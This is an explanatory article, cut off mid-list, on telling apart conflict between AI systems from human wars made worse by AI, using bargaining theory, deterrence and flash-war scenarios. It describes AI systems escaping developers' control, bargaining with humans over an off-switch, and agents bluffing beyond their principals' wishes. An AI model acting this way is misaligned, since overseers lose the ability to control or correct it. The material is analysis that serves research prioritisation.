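# Conflict between AI systems and human conflict worsened by AI: keeping the two apart when setting research priorities

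## What separates conflict between AI systems from human conflict made worse by AI?

"AI conflict" is a common label for two different dangers. *AI-to-AI conflict* is costly conflict in which AI systems themselves decide whether to fight, threaten or settle. *AI-exacerbated human conflict* is war or rivalry in which humans make the decisions, but AI makes the conflict more likely, faster or more destructive. Researchers in AI safety, game theory and international relations study both, often with the same models. The distinction matters because mostly different people are in a position to prevent each kind of conflict.

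Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario of human conflict called "60 Second War". (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) The United States and China are at odds over Taiwan and over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They race to arm themselves with engineered pathogens, AI-driven drone swarms and new kinds of nuclear weapon. China invades Taiwan, and the war that follows does more damage than a nuclear war would have. This is a human conflict because governments make the decisions, even though AI is involved throughout.

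In an invented case of conflict between AI systems, two systems have escaped their developers' control and pursue goals that nobody intended. They compete for the same cluster of data centres. Before learning of the other's commitment, each irrevocably commits to destroying the cluster unless the other settles for a third of it. Neither does, so the cluster is destroyed. No government gave an order, and the two developers may have been on excellent terms.

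A research funder with a fixed budget would treat these as separate problems. For the war over Taiwan, it might fund work on arms control, crisis communication between the two capitals, or limits on what armed forces may automate, and the researchers could learn from a long record of human wars. None of that work would have saved the data centres. The useful research there concerns how developers train a system to bargain, what they let it commit itself to, and how they keep it from escaping, and it has no historical record of such wars to draw on. The most familiar remedy in AI safety, making AI systems do what their owners want, would probably have prevented the fire, but it would do nothing about the invasion of Taiwan, because the drones there already fly exactly as their owners wish.

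### Three questions and two tests

Three questions help tell these conflicts apart: whose aims clash, who decides whether to fight or settle, and what role AI plays. AI can be something the parties fight over, a weapon, an adviser or a decision-maker.

AI is a *stake* when states quarrel over who will have it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that states could start an arms race, and fear being overtaken, merely because the first to build AI far beyond human ability might dominate all the others. They note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. AI is a *weapon* when it is used in a drone swarm or helps someone design a pathogen or break into a network. Martin compares eight weapons technologies that AI could enhance and rates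 bioweapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers.

An AI system acting as an *adviser* recommends a move that a human then makes or declines. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point to military planning tools that Palantir has built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to the US Department of Defense's evaluations of such models for similar work. Only an AI system acting as a *decider* chooses for itself whether to attack, concede or walk away, within whatever limits somebody has set.

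In AI-exacerbated human conflict, humans have clashing aims and make the decisions, while AI is what they are fighting over, a weapon or an adviser, and sometimes all three. In AI-to-AI conflict, AI systems make the decisions, but the clashing aims may be their own or those of human rivals. *Delegated conflict* falls in between, with AI agents making decisions for human principals who are at odds. A *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts.

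Two thought experiments help separate these kinds of conflict. If the human quarrel vanished overnight, would the conflict remain? The answer shows where the clash of aims comes from. If the AI were replaced by obedient, competent staff with the same tools and no aims beyond their employer's, would the conflict remain? That answer shows whether anything went wrong because an AI system, rather than a loyal subordinate, was doing the job. The table applies both tests to five cases. In the last case, the systems are *misaligned*, meaning their aims differ from those their principals wanted them to have.

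| Case | Who decides | AI's part | Would it remain without the human quarrel? | Would it remain with obedient, competent staff in the AI's place? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over who builds advanced AI first | Governments | Stake | No | Yes | AI-exacerbated human conflict |
| A general using an AI adviser | The general | Adviser | No | Usually | AI-exacerbated human conflict |
| Negotiating agents of two rival firms | The agents, within their instructions | Decider | No | Depends on why the talks failed | Delegated conflict |
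| Automated forces of two states | The software, under standing orders | Weapon and decider | Mostly no | Depends on what set off the fighting | Delegated conflict |
| Two misaligned AI systems | The AI systems | Decider | Yes | No | AI-to-AI conflict |

A war over who builds advanced AI first would be a human conflict made worse by AI. States would be fighting over what the AI is worth to its owner, and its conduct would play no part because it would not exist yet. For the same reason, nobody could replace it with human staff to see whether the conflict remained. But if the prize were a workforce of a million tireless, loyal geniuses instead, it would be just as tempting.

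The general's case is classified correctly in the table only if the general really makes the decision. Rendall and colleagues warn that decision-makers who do not recognise an AI system's limits may rely too much on its judgement, including in a crisis. A general who approves whatever the system recommends has in effect delegated the decision to it. The answer to the question about the staff then changes from "usually" to "perhaps not", because a competent human adviser might have recommended something else.

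Neither test measures how much AI affected a conflict. Two states with AI advisers might have fought the same war without them, in which case AI did not make the conflict worse. Calling a human conflict AI-exacerbated requires comparing it with what would have happened without the AI, which is much harder than deciding which category the conflict belongs to.

### Why delegated conflict is hard to sort

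The two "depends" answers in the table have a common explanation, and game theorists have worked out part of it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models delegation as two games that share the same moves, all made by the agents, but have separate payoffs for agents and principals. Formally, a delegation game is a triple (*S*, *u*, *û*), where *S* is the set of possible combinations of strategies, *u* gives the agents' utilities and *û* gives the principals'. Sourbut and colleagues call it a problem of control when an agent does not act as its principal would prefer, and a problem of cooperation when the agents fail to work well together.

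Either problem may come from a mismatch of preferences or a lack of competence. Sourbut and colleagues measure both for control. To measure how well preferences match, they rescale the agent's and principal's utility functions to a common form and subtract half the distance between them from one, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. They measure competence by where an agent's response falls between its worst and best available responses, as a fraction of that range, given what the others are doing.

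Sourbut and colleagues use a running example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn, worth 6 to it, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beach road. If each car's goals exactly match its passenger's, the autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 against 2 if the other car takes it too, 6 against 0 if not). So both take it, and each gets 3. Taking turns on an empty autobahn would have given each an average of 4, so the passengers lose out even though each has perfect control of their car. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss to the principals (here, the passengers) can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, and even when the game has only one equilibrium, meaning only one combination of strategies from which no player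 would gain by deviating alone.

In the staff test, obedient, competent chauffeurs would sit in the same traffic jam as the cars if two passengers wanted the same road, so that conflict looks human. But if the jam happened because one car misread its passenger, who would gladly have taken the beach road, the conflict looks like the AI's doing, since a competent chauffeur would have known that. The same goes for the negotiating agents in the table, whose talks collapse and leave the two firms in court. An outsider can't tell from the lawsuit whether the firms' interests left so little room that good human negotiators would also have failed, or whether one agent bluffed in a way that its firm would never have allowed.

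Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if those actors have diverging interests. Most people in the field use "alignment" here to mean *intent alignment*, in which an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. Because intent alignment concerns one system and its principal, it doesn't determine how two aligned systems with different principals will treat each other. It also doesn't guarantee that the principals would stand by the agents' choices after careful reflection. When none of the principals would, some researchers call the result *unendorsed conflict*.

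The line also blurs when people make a decision long before the event and leave machinery to carry it out. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons. If it had ever fired, the officials who built it would have made the decision in one sense and the system in another. Sourbut and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that principals delegate completely, but in practice delegation ranges from a system that drafts offers for a manager to approve to one that commands forces under standing orders. Speed also makes the staff test ambiguous. Human officers with the same weapons might hesitate for ten minutes and so avert a war. The test would then attribute the war to the AI, even though the software followed its orders exactly.

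Writers draw the boundary in different places. Martin counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decision-making is its main cause, and excludes only those that AI causes by acting clearly and directly against its operators' decisions. An aligned AI that wages an exterminating war for its owners therefore counts as misuse. So do cases where automated systems miscalculate and escalate, which Martin files under "War", a category he took unchanged from an earlier survey of AI researchers. Someone who studies how artificial agents bargain could just as reasonably classify the same events as conflict between AI systems, because AI agents made the decision that failed. The choice of label matters little to a funder, who would do better to treat delegated conflict as its own category and find out which failure caused each case. Failures of control call for work on the agent and its principal, while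 failures of cooperation call for work on how agents deal with each other or for diplomacy between the principals.

### Conflict between humans and AI

AI systems could also go to war with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals at odds with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The level of power matters to his analysis because much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. He argues that in the wide range between these extremes, the usual obstacles to peace are especially large.

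One obstacle Goldstein describes is that people and AI systems may well disagree about who would win a war. People find AI capabilities hard to measure, a score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this sort to learn from. Another is that if AI systems keep getting more capable, perhaps in sudden jumps, people cannot count on a bargain struck today. The last obstacle is to keeping a war limited once it has begun. Human enemies have often found tacit stopping places, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and so no matching points at which both sides would expect the other to stop. Goldstein does not assume that the AI systems would have a state, since he also counts a guerrilla campaign or a civil war inside a human country as war.

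A war between humans and AI systems gets the same results from both tests as a war between two misaligned AI systems. It could continue even if every human dispute ended, but not if obedient staff replaced the AI systems. The two kinds of war differ only in whose aims clash. That distinction is worth keeping because human–AI conflict is one form of a larger problem, the loss of human control over AI, which already has its own literature and remedies. Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions, none of which is aimed at keeping the peace between two AI systems or between two states. Rendall and colleagues similarly divide the dangers of a race to AGI: a state may lose the race, the race may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of what it builds. Treating human–AI conflict as a third kind makes the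 other two easier to compare.

### Why parties fight when both would gain by settling

Most disputes do not end in a fight. The standard account of why some do comes from the study of war between states. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because both sides know war is destructive, they ought to be able to find a deal that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they did not find that better deal, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

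Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4, and each side loses 20 from the fighting whoever wins. On average, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. These add up to only 60 because the fight destroys 40. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. For example, a split of 60 for A and 40 for B leaves each side 20 better off.

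This set of splits is the *bargaining range*. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Fearon's result requires three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither side is risk-seeking; and the prize is divisible. He also treats each side as a single actor that bears its own costs.

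Hammond and colleagues use the word *conflict* more broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly overlapping and partly differing aims that could be better for one party without being worse for another. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. War qualifies, since both sides in the example could have had more. So do lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. Hammond and colleagues also mention an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one, which benefits only its user. They acknowledge that many people use the word more narrowly. The broad sense is useful in theory because it shows what a war and a traffic jam have in common. It is a poor guide to priorities because, by this standard, conflicts between AI agents could be very frequent and almost all trivial.

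Fearon gives three reasons why two sensible parties might fail to settle somewhere between 40 and 80. The first is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A does not know what fighting would cost B. It may be 20, as before, or only 5. A low-cost B expects 35 from a war and will refuse any split that gives A more than 65. A can demand 65, which B will accept whatever its cost. Or A can demand 80, which only a high-cost B will accept, and go to war for an expected 40 if B refuses. Demanding 80 gives A the higher expected return whenever A puts the chance of a high cost above 0.625. So A may accept a risk of war of nearly three in eight without making any mistake in its reasoning. B can say that its cost is low, but A has no reason to believe it, because a high-cost B would say the same.

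Disagreement about the odds can also prevent a settlement. If each side believes that it will win with probability 0.8, each expects 60 from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that the disagreement alone doesn't explain the fight, since the two sides could compare what they know. They don't because each can get a better deal by looking stronger than it is, and a side that reveals how it plans to win may ruin the plan. Two sides with the same facts may also reach different estimates because the world is complicated, but Fearon attributes that to the limits of their reasoning and leaves it outside his strictly rational account.

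*Commitment problems* can arise even when nobody hides anything. Both sides prefer some settlement to war, but both know that one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather leave the other in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the numerical example, suppose striking first improves a side's chances, so that A wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks and only 0.4 if B does. A now expects 65 from a surprise attack and B expects 40. Keeping both from attacking would take 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Both sides still prefer some splits to an open war, but there is nobody to enforce them.

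Shifting power creates another commitment problem. A side that expects to grow weaker may fight now because its rising rival cannot commit to limiting its demands once it is strong. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem in human conflict by considering how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The prospects look poor if adversaries are certain that the United States will have the advantage and want to use it, but considerably better if they have doubts. The problem is worse when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. AI systems that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later round of bargaining, so compromise is hard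 to find.

The remaining reason is *indivisible stakes*, which Fearon finds less convincing. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, but rivals can usually pay compensation, trade concessions on another matter, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, with A's chance set at 0.6. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 20 more for each than a war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word, while fighting is still worth 40. This incentive to break the agreement helps show why Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems rather than a separate explanation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasons to a pre-emptive war over AI, also gives indivisibility little weight and commitment the most.

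Fearon's model does not depend on whether the parties are states or machines. In his own example, "two people (or states)" divide 100 dollars. Rendall and colleagues cite him on how states might misjudge each other's strength in an AI race, and Goldstein applies the model to a war between AI and humanity. A textbook chapter titled *Conflict* lists power shifts, information problems and indivisible stakes as factors that might lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Using the same model for both dangers is helpful, but it also makes them easy to confuse. The model shows that a given obstacle to agreement can lead to fighting. Whether that obstacle is present is a factual question, and the answer may be different for two governments than for two AI systems.

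Delegation affects bargaining mainly through how the agents weigh the costs of fighting. In the original example, a fight costs each principal 20. If careless design leaves both agents giving that loss no weight, A's agent values a fight at 60 and B's agent values it at 40. The agents' bargaining range then shrinks to a single point, the split of 60 to 40, where neither gains anything by settling, although the principals' own range does not change. Fearon mentions but sets aside a human counterpart, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs.

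Some terms from the wider AI debate correspond to parts of the model. The number of bargainers depends on whether the world is *multipolar*, with several rivals holding power over advanced AI, or *unipolar*, with one dominant actor. *Takeoff speed*, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, affects how suddenly the odds of victory can shift. The model includes only the costs that matter to the parties themselves, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, however large. This omission is serious for people mainly concerned with *s-risk*, the risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, because the beings who suffered most in a conflict might have no say in the bargaining.

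## How could AI make human wars likelier or more destructive?

AI could make war more likely by adding to the obstacles that stop rivals from settling, or it could make wars more destructive. Martin separates these effects by dividing the path to catastrophe into five steps: AI becomes capable of helping with a weapon, somebody builds the weapon, a war starts, the war escalates, and the escalated war ends civilisation. A technology may matter at one step but not another. In his example, raising the yield of nuclear weapons from megatons to gigatons probably wouldn't increase tensions much but would make any nuclear war far worse.

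Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have concentrated on how wars start. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak list six possible causes: shifts in the balance of power, preventive war, aggression that demands less of the attacker, leaders turning to conflict abroad in response to upheaval at home, accidents with military AI, and bad advice from AI systems. In all of these except accidents, a human leader chooses to fight, and AI changes what that leader fears, hopes for or believes.

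### Fear of falling behind

States have long gone to war out of fear of a rising rival, and AI could make the expected shift in power larger and more sudden. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage a state might gain from AI far beyond human ability. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies by means such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could make those deterrents ineffective too.

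Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The precedents show that serious people contemplate preventive war against a rising rival, but they don't show that governments readily start one.

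How much a government has to fear from a rival's lead in AI depends on what advanced AI could do in a war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of developing AGI first are easy to overstate, because enemies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would face the difficulties that make decisive victory rare in wars between great powers. Policymakers who accept this have less reason to strike early. But a government that believes a rival is months from supremacy could start a war even if it is wrong, and such mistakes are easy to make while nobody knows how close anyone is. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the risks are greatest in this ambiguous period before AGI.

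AI could also raise the stakes of a rivalry, so that leaders refuse concessions they would otherwise make. In the earlier bargaining example, the prize was worth 100 and a war cost each side 20. The two sides could overestimate their chances of winning by a combined total of up to 40 percentage points and still find a split that both preferred to war. If the prize were instead control of advanced AI, worth 400, and the costs of war stayed the same, that margin would fall to 10 points. Two governments that each put their chance of winning at 56 per cent would each expect 204 from a war, and no division of 400 can give both that much. A war over such a prize might also cost more, which would restore some of the margin.

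High stakes can make leaders accept more danger from the technology itself. Hendrycks and colleagues report that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than ten per cent risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A state would then have reason to fear its rival's project whether the project succeeded or failed.

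### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think this shared fear could keep the peace. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because any attack would bring a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has little to gain from trying. The rivals might start by covertly degrading a training run, then move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

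They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack. They expect that satellites would be able to see a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, and that China would respond before it was finished. They recommend that states keep the arrangement stable by spelling out in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

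Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this the central objection. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 80 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit projects that posed no such threat, and it would still miss one real bid in five.

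Timing is another difficulty. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, points out that interdiction only works if outsiders can detect and interrupt progress at some point before smarter-than-human systems exist. There might be no such point if the decisive step were a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the scheme.

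Others object to the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call it "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. This reply answers the moral objection better than the strategic one. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur acts on an estimate of what a rival is about to achieve. If the rival sees the sabotage as an unprovoked first strike, an arrangement meant to prevent war could start one. Such worries lead Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, to prefer mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

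### The survival of nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side having enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. States protect these weapons by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could find the launchers and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, while better missile defences could intercept any surviving missiles fired in return. A leader who feared such an attack might build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or fire them early in a crisis before they could be destroyed.

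Finding every weapon is very hard. If a system had an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each of 20 launchers, it would find all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time. A rational attacker wouldn't accept those odds, but the defender doesn't know the real figure. A RAND study reported in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) concludes that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. North Korea might respond by building more launchers, and Russia by turning to weapons that are harder to detect, such as an autonomous nuclear torpedo.

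AI may help militaries hide their own forces as well as find their opponents'. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions, and Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military use AI for deception. Convincing decoys would protect a nuclear force from a first strike, but they would also make it harder for either side to tell what the other is doing. In a crisis, the added uncertainty would outweigh the protection.

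### Flash war

In a *flash war*, automated forces on two sides attack and counter-attack so quickly that serious fighting starts before any leader can stop it. The name echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms that reacted to one another's sales helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. A flash war would be harder to recover from, because missile strikes can't be reversed, whereas share prices regained most of the loss the same day.

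People make their decisions early, when they choose what to automate. Commanders on both sides may prefer to keep people in charge everywhere, but a force that waits for human approval could lose its ships to one that doesn't, so each side automates to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people losing control "through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) likewise warns that authority is moving from people to machines in ways that perhaps nobody deliberately chose.

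Once both sides have deployed software that returns fire automatically, a single error is enough to start a war. If a sensor on side A registers an exercise as an attack, A's software fires back. B's software then detects a real attack and returns fire. Every step after the sensor error may follow the rules that humans set. More accurate systems would therefore reduce the number of false starts but would not stop an exchange once it had begun.

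Those rules determine how quickly the exchange grows. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with one that is 20 per cent larger, because its designers thought a weaker reply would invite more attacks. An attack of size 1 grows to about 6 after ten replies and to 38 after twenty. If human staffs needed a day for each reply, leaders would have nearly three weeks to telephone each other before the twentieth reply, but at one reply a minute they would have twenty minutes. If each reply were 20 per cent smaller than the attack, the exchange would die out at any speed, so a flash war is dangerous because it combines speed with rules that escalate.

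In 2014 Edward Snowden described MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program that would automatically retaliate against the source of a cyberattack. The best-known argument against automatic retaliation is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in September 1983. He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

A flash war is a delegated conflict. Some writers class it as human conflict worsened by AI, because it grows out of a human quarrel and leaders wrote the standing orders. Others class it as conflict between AI systems, because the two artificial agents had no way to signal that the first shot was a mistake. An agreed signal for standing down might have prevented the war even if the states had remained enemies. The more closely the software follows fixed rules, the more the war resembles a human conflict,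 whereas software that judges for itself whether the enemy is bluffing and whether to stop makes it more like a conflict between AI systems.

Two of Martin's scenarios come close to flash war. In "Catalytic Conflict", a Russian monitoring system mistakes a military exercise for a drone attack, NATO forces panic, and NATO's heads of government order a pre-emptive strike. In the "60 Second War", China's leaders start the war deliberately, but both sides have delegated so much to AI that nobody can recall the forces afterwards. A war can thus begin as a human conflict made worse by AI and become one delegated to AI within the hour.

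Martin himself finds it hard to imagine that anyone would launch nuclear weapons without consulting a head of state. Futurism reports that an American official said the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to bring AI into nuclear command. Human approval may not be enough for conventional weapons either. In the fictional crisis that opens *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Chinese commanders require a human to give the final order to fire a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon malfunctions, fires on an American ship and kills soldiers, and the two countries come to the brink of war.

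### Bad advice and hidden attackers

Having a human make the final decision is a safeguard only if that person has sound information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon and that the danger lies in human decisions. AI could still influence those decisions. Futurism reports a fear that officials could end up in a nuclear conflict because a flawed AI system's output led them to believe it was unavoidable.

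An AI system that advises leaders can mislead them without any obvious malfunction. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that military training data may contain too many examples from certain regions or types of conflict, which distorts the predictions. Great-power crises are rare, so a system trained mainly on other wars could be confident but wrong about the crises that matter most. Burdette et al. also worry about very hawkish advice, a tendency that researchers have looked for by having language models play wargames. Leaders have long had hawkish human advisers and have often overruled them. AI advice adds a new danger if leaders trust it more than human advice, or if every ministry consults the same system and they all make the same mistake.

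Leaders may also not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI-assisted cyberattacks could be harder to trace, giving attackers who expect to escape blame less reason to hold back. The victim would then have to decide whether to retaliate on weak evidence, and might strike the wrong country. Poor attribution would also cause problems for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a training run failed, its operators might not know whether a rival had sabotaged it or their own engineers had made a mistake, and when tensions were high they might well assume sabotage.

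### Cheaper and deadlier weapons

If drones replace soldiers, a leader can attack without expecting many of their own troops to die. In the bargaining example, cutting each side's losses from fighting from 20 to 5 reduces the margin for overestimation from 40 points to 10, just as quadrupling the prize did. The evidence that replacing soldiers with machines increases public support for war is weak so far. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, but the study covers one scenario in one country, and leaders may care about losses that the public ignores.

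AI could also make wars more destructive without making anyone more willing to fight. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches household thermostats on and off every few minutes until the surges burn out transformers that take years to replace. They think attackers have the advantage because operators of power and water systems often leave old software unpatched for years. Martin expects AI to help early with cyberattacks, because most of the work is done in software, and with bioweapons, because the main barrier today is a lack of expertise. More speculatively, he considers pure fusion bombs, which would escape most nuclear arms control because it relies on restricting uranium and plutonium, and these bombs would need neither.

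It is less clear whether states would use the worst weapons. Martin calls an untargeted pathogen tactically useless because it would also kill the attacker's own population. Yet the Soviet Union spent decades on biological weapons of doubtful military value. Terrorists may be less deterred by the lack of a military purpose, but their attack would lead to war between states only if one government blamed another for it.

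### AI in recent wars

Armed forces already use AI to advise officers and to control weapons. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* names the United States, Israel and Ukraine as the main users. In Gaza, Israeli forces have used software to propose targets for officers to approve. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The military analyst Paul Scharre, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, expects a larger change over the next several decades, when swarms of autonomous drones may fight together in the air, on land and at sea.

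Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Israel went to war in Gaza in 2023 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, so these wars offer little evidence about AI as a cause of war. They could in principle show how AI affects the pace of fighting or the number of deaths. But armies publish little about how their systems perform, and outsiders struggle to separate the effect of the software from that of cheap drones, plentiful ammunition or looser rules about whom to attack. Neither war shows how AI would affect a crisis between two nuclear powers that both rely on it.

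### How likely is a major war?

Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak conclude that none of their six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. These are good reasons to doubt that a leader would start a great-power war just because AI made victory look easier. They are weaker for flash war, which could leave no time for human oversight, and for the tracking of nuclear launchers, which could undermine deterrence by making the weapons less likely to survive an attack. AI could also make a war that began for some other reason deadlier.

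Martin is more worried and considers war the biggest threat among the kinds of AI misuse he surveys. He rates the "60 Second War" 4 out of 10 for plausibility and 9 out of 10 for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He rates "Catalytic Conflict" 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. He says the scores reflect "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous analysis, and they assume a world ten to twenty years ahead that AI has already transformed. A plausibility score of 4 does not mean a 40 per cent chance. He took his starting scenarios from a 2019 survey of AI researchers, whose median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

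The severity rating of 9 depends on weapons worse than any that exist today, because Martin doubts that nuclear war alone would cause extinction. RAND researchers quoted by The Sociable likewise found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. It starts from the historical rate of about two such wars per century over 500 years, which implies a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the 80 years without one since 1945 had a one-in-five chance of happening by luck. The profile puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. Both estimates cover war from every cause, so a funder who wants to know how much danger AI adds would need to subtract a matching estimate for a world without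 advanced AI.

### How AI could help to prevent war

Some of the same technology could remove obstacles to peace. War on the Rocks (2022) describes how machine learning, drones and large amounts of data could together extend surveillance and early warning over long distances. Better early warning would give leaders fewer false alarms and more time. According to MIT Technology Review, RAND's 2018 study also found that AI could support stability by giving states new ways to gather and analyse information about nuclear capabilities. This helps in the bargaining model because rivals who know each other's strength have less to disagree about.

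*AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes tools that help leaders make sense of a changing world, and AI judges that both sides trust. A state under inspection often can't prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets. An AI judge might solve this old problem by inspecting a secret site, reporting only whether the state had complied, and then erasing all the other data it had collected. But each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the judge, which may be almost as hard as trusting the other government itself.

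Sensors that let a state count its rival's missiles to monitor a treaty could also help it target them. This ability supports an agreement if both states gain it together and their weapons can survive an attack, but if one gains it first, the other may think its rival is preparing a disarming strike.

AI's good and bad effects on the risk of war don't necessarily cancel out. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from the view that AI might be equally likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, a tenfold cut removes 0.9 percentage points and a tenfold rise adds 9, so an even chance of either raises the average risk to about 5 per cent. This is a reason to speed up the uses of AI that reduce the risk rather than wait to see which effect is larger.

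## How could AI systems come to fight one another?

AI systems that make their own decisions could fight for the same reasons as states, and for a few reasons that states rarely have. The most systematic account comes from researchers linked to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering from advanced AI. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out what would have to be true for research on AI-to-AI conflict to achieve something that ordinary work on AI capabilities and alignment would not. Both of their main conditions must hold, but each can hold in either of two ways:

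- AI systems do not always avoid costly conflict, because
  - some of them do not find it costly, or
  - they become able to fight before they become able to settle.
- Intent alignment does not make work on conflict redundant, because
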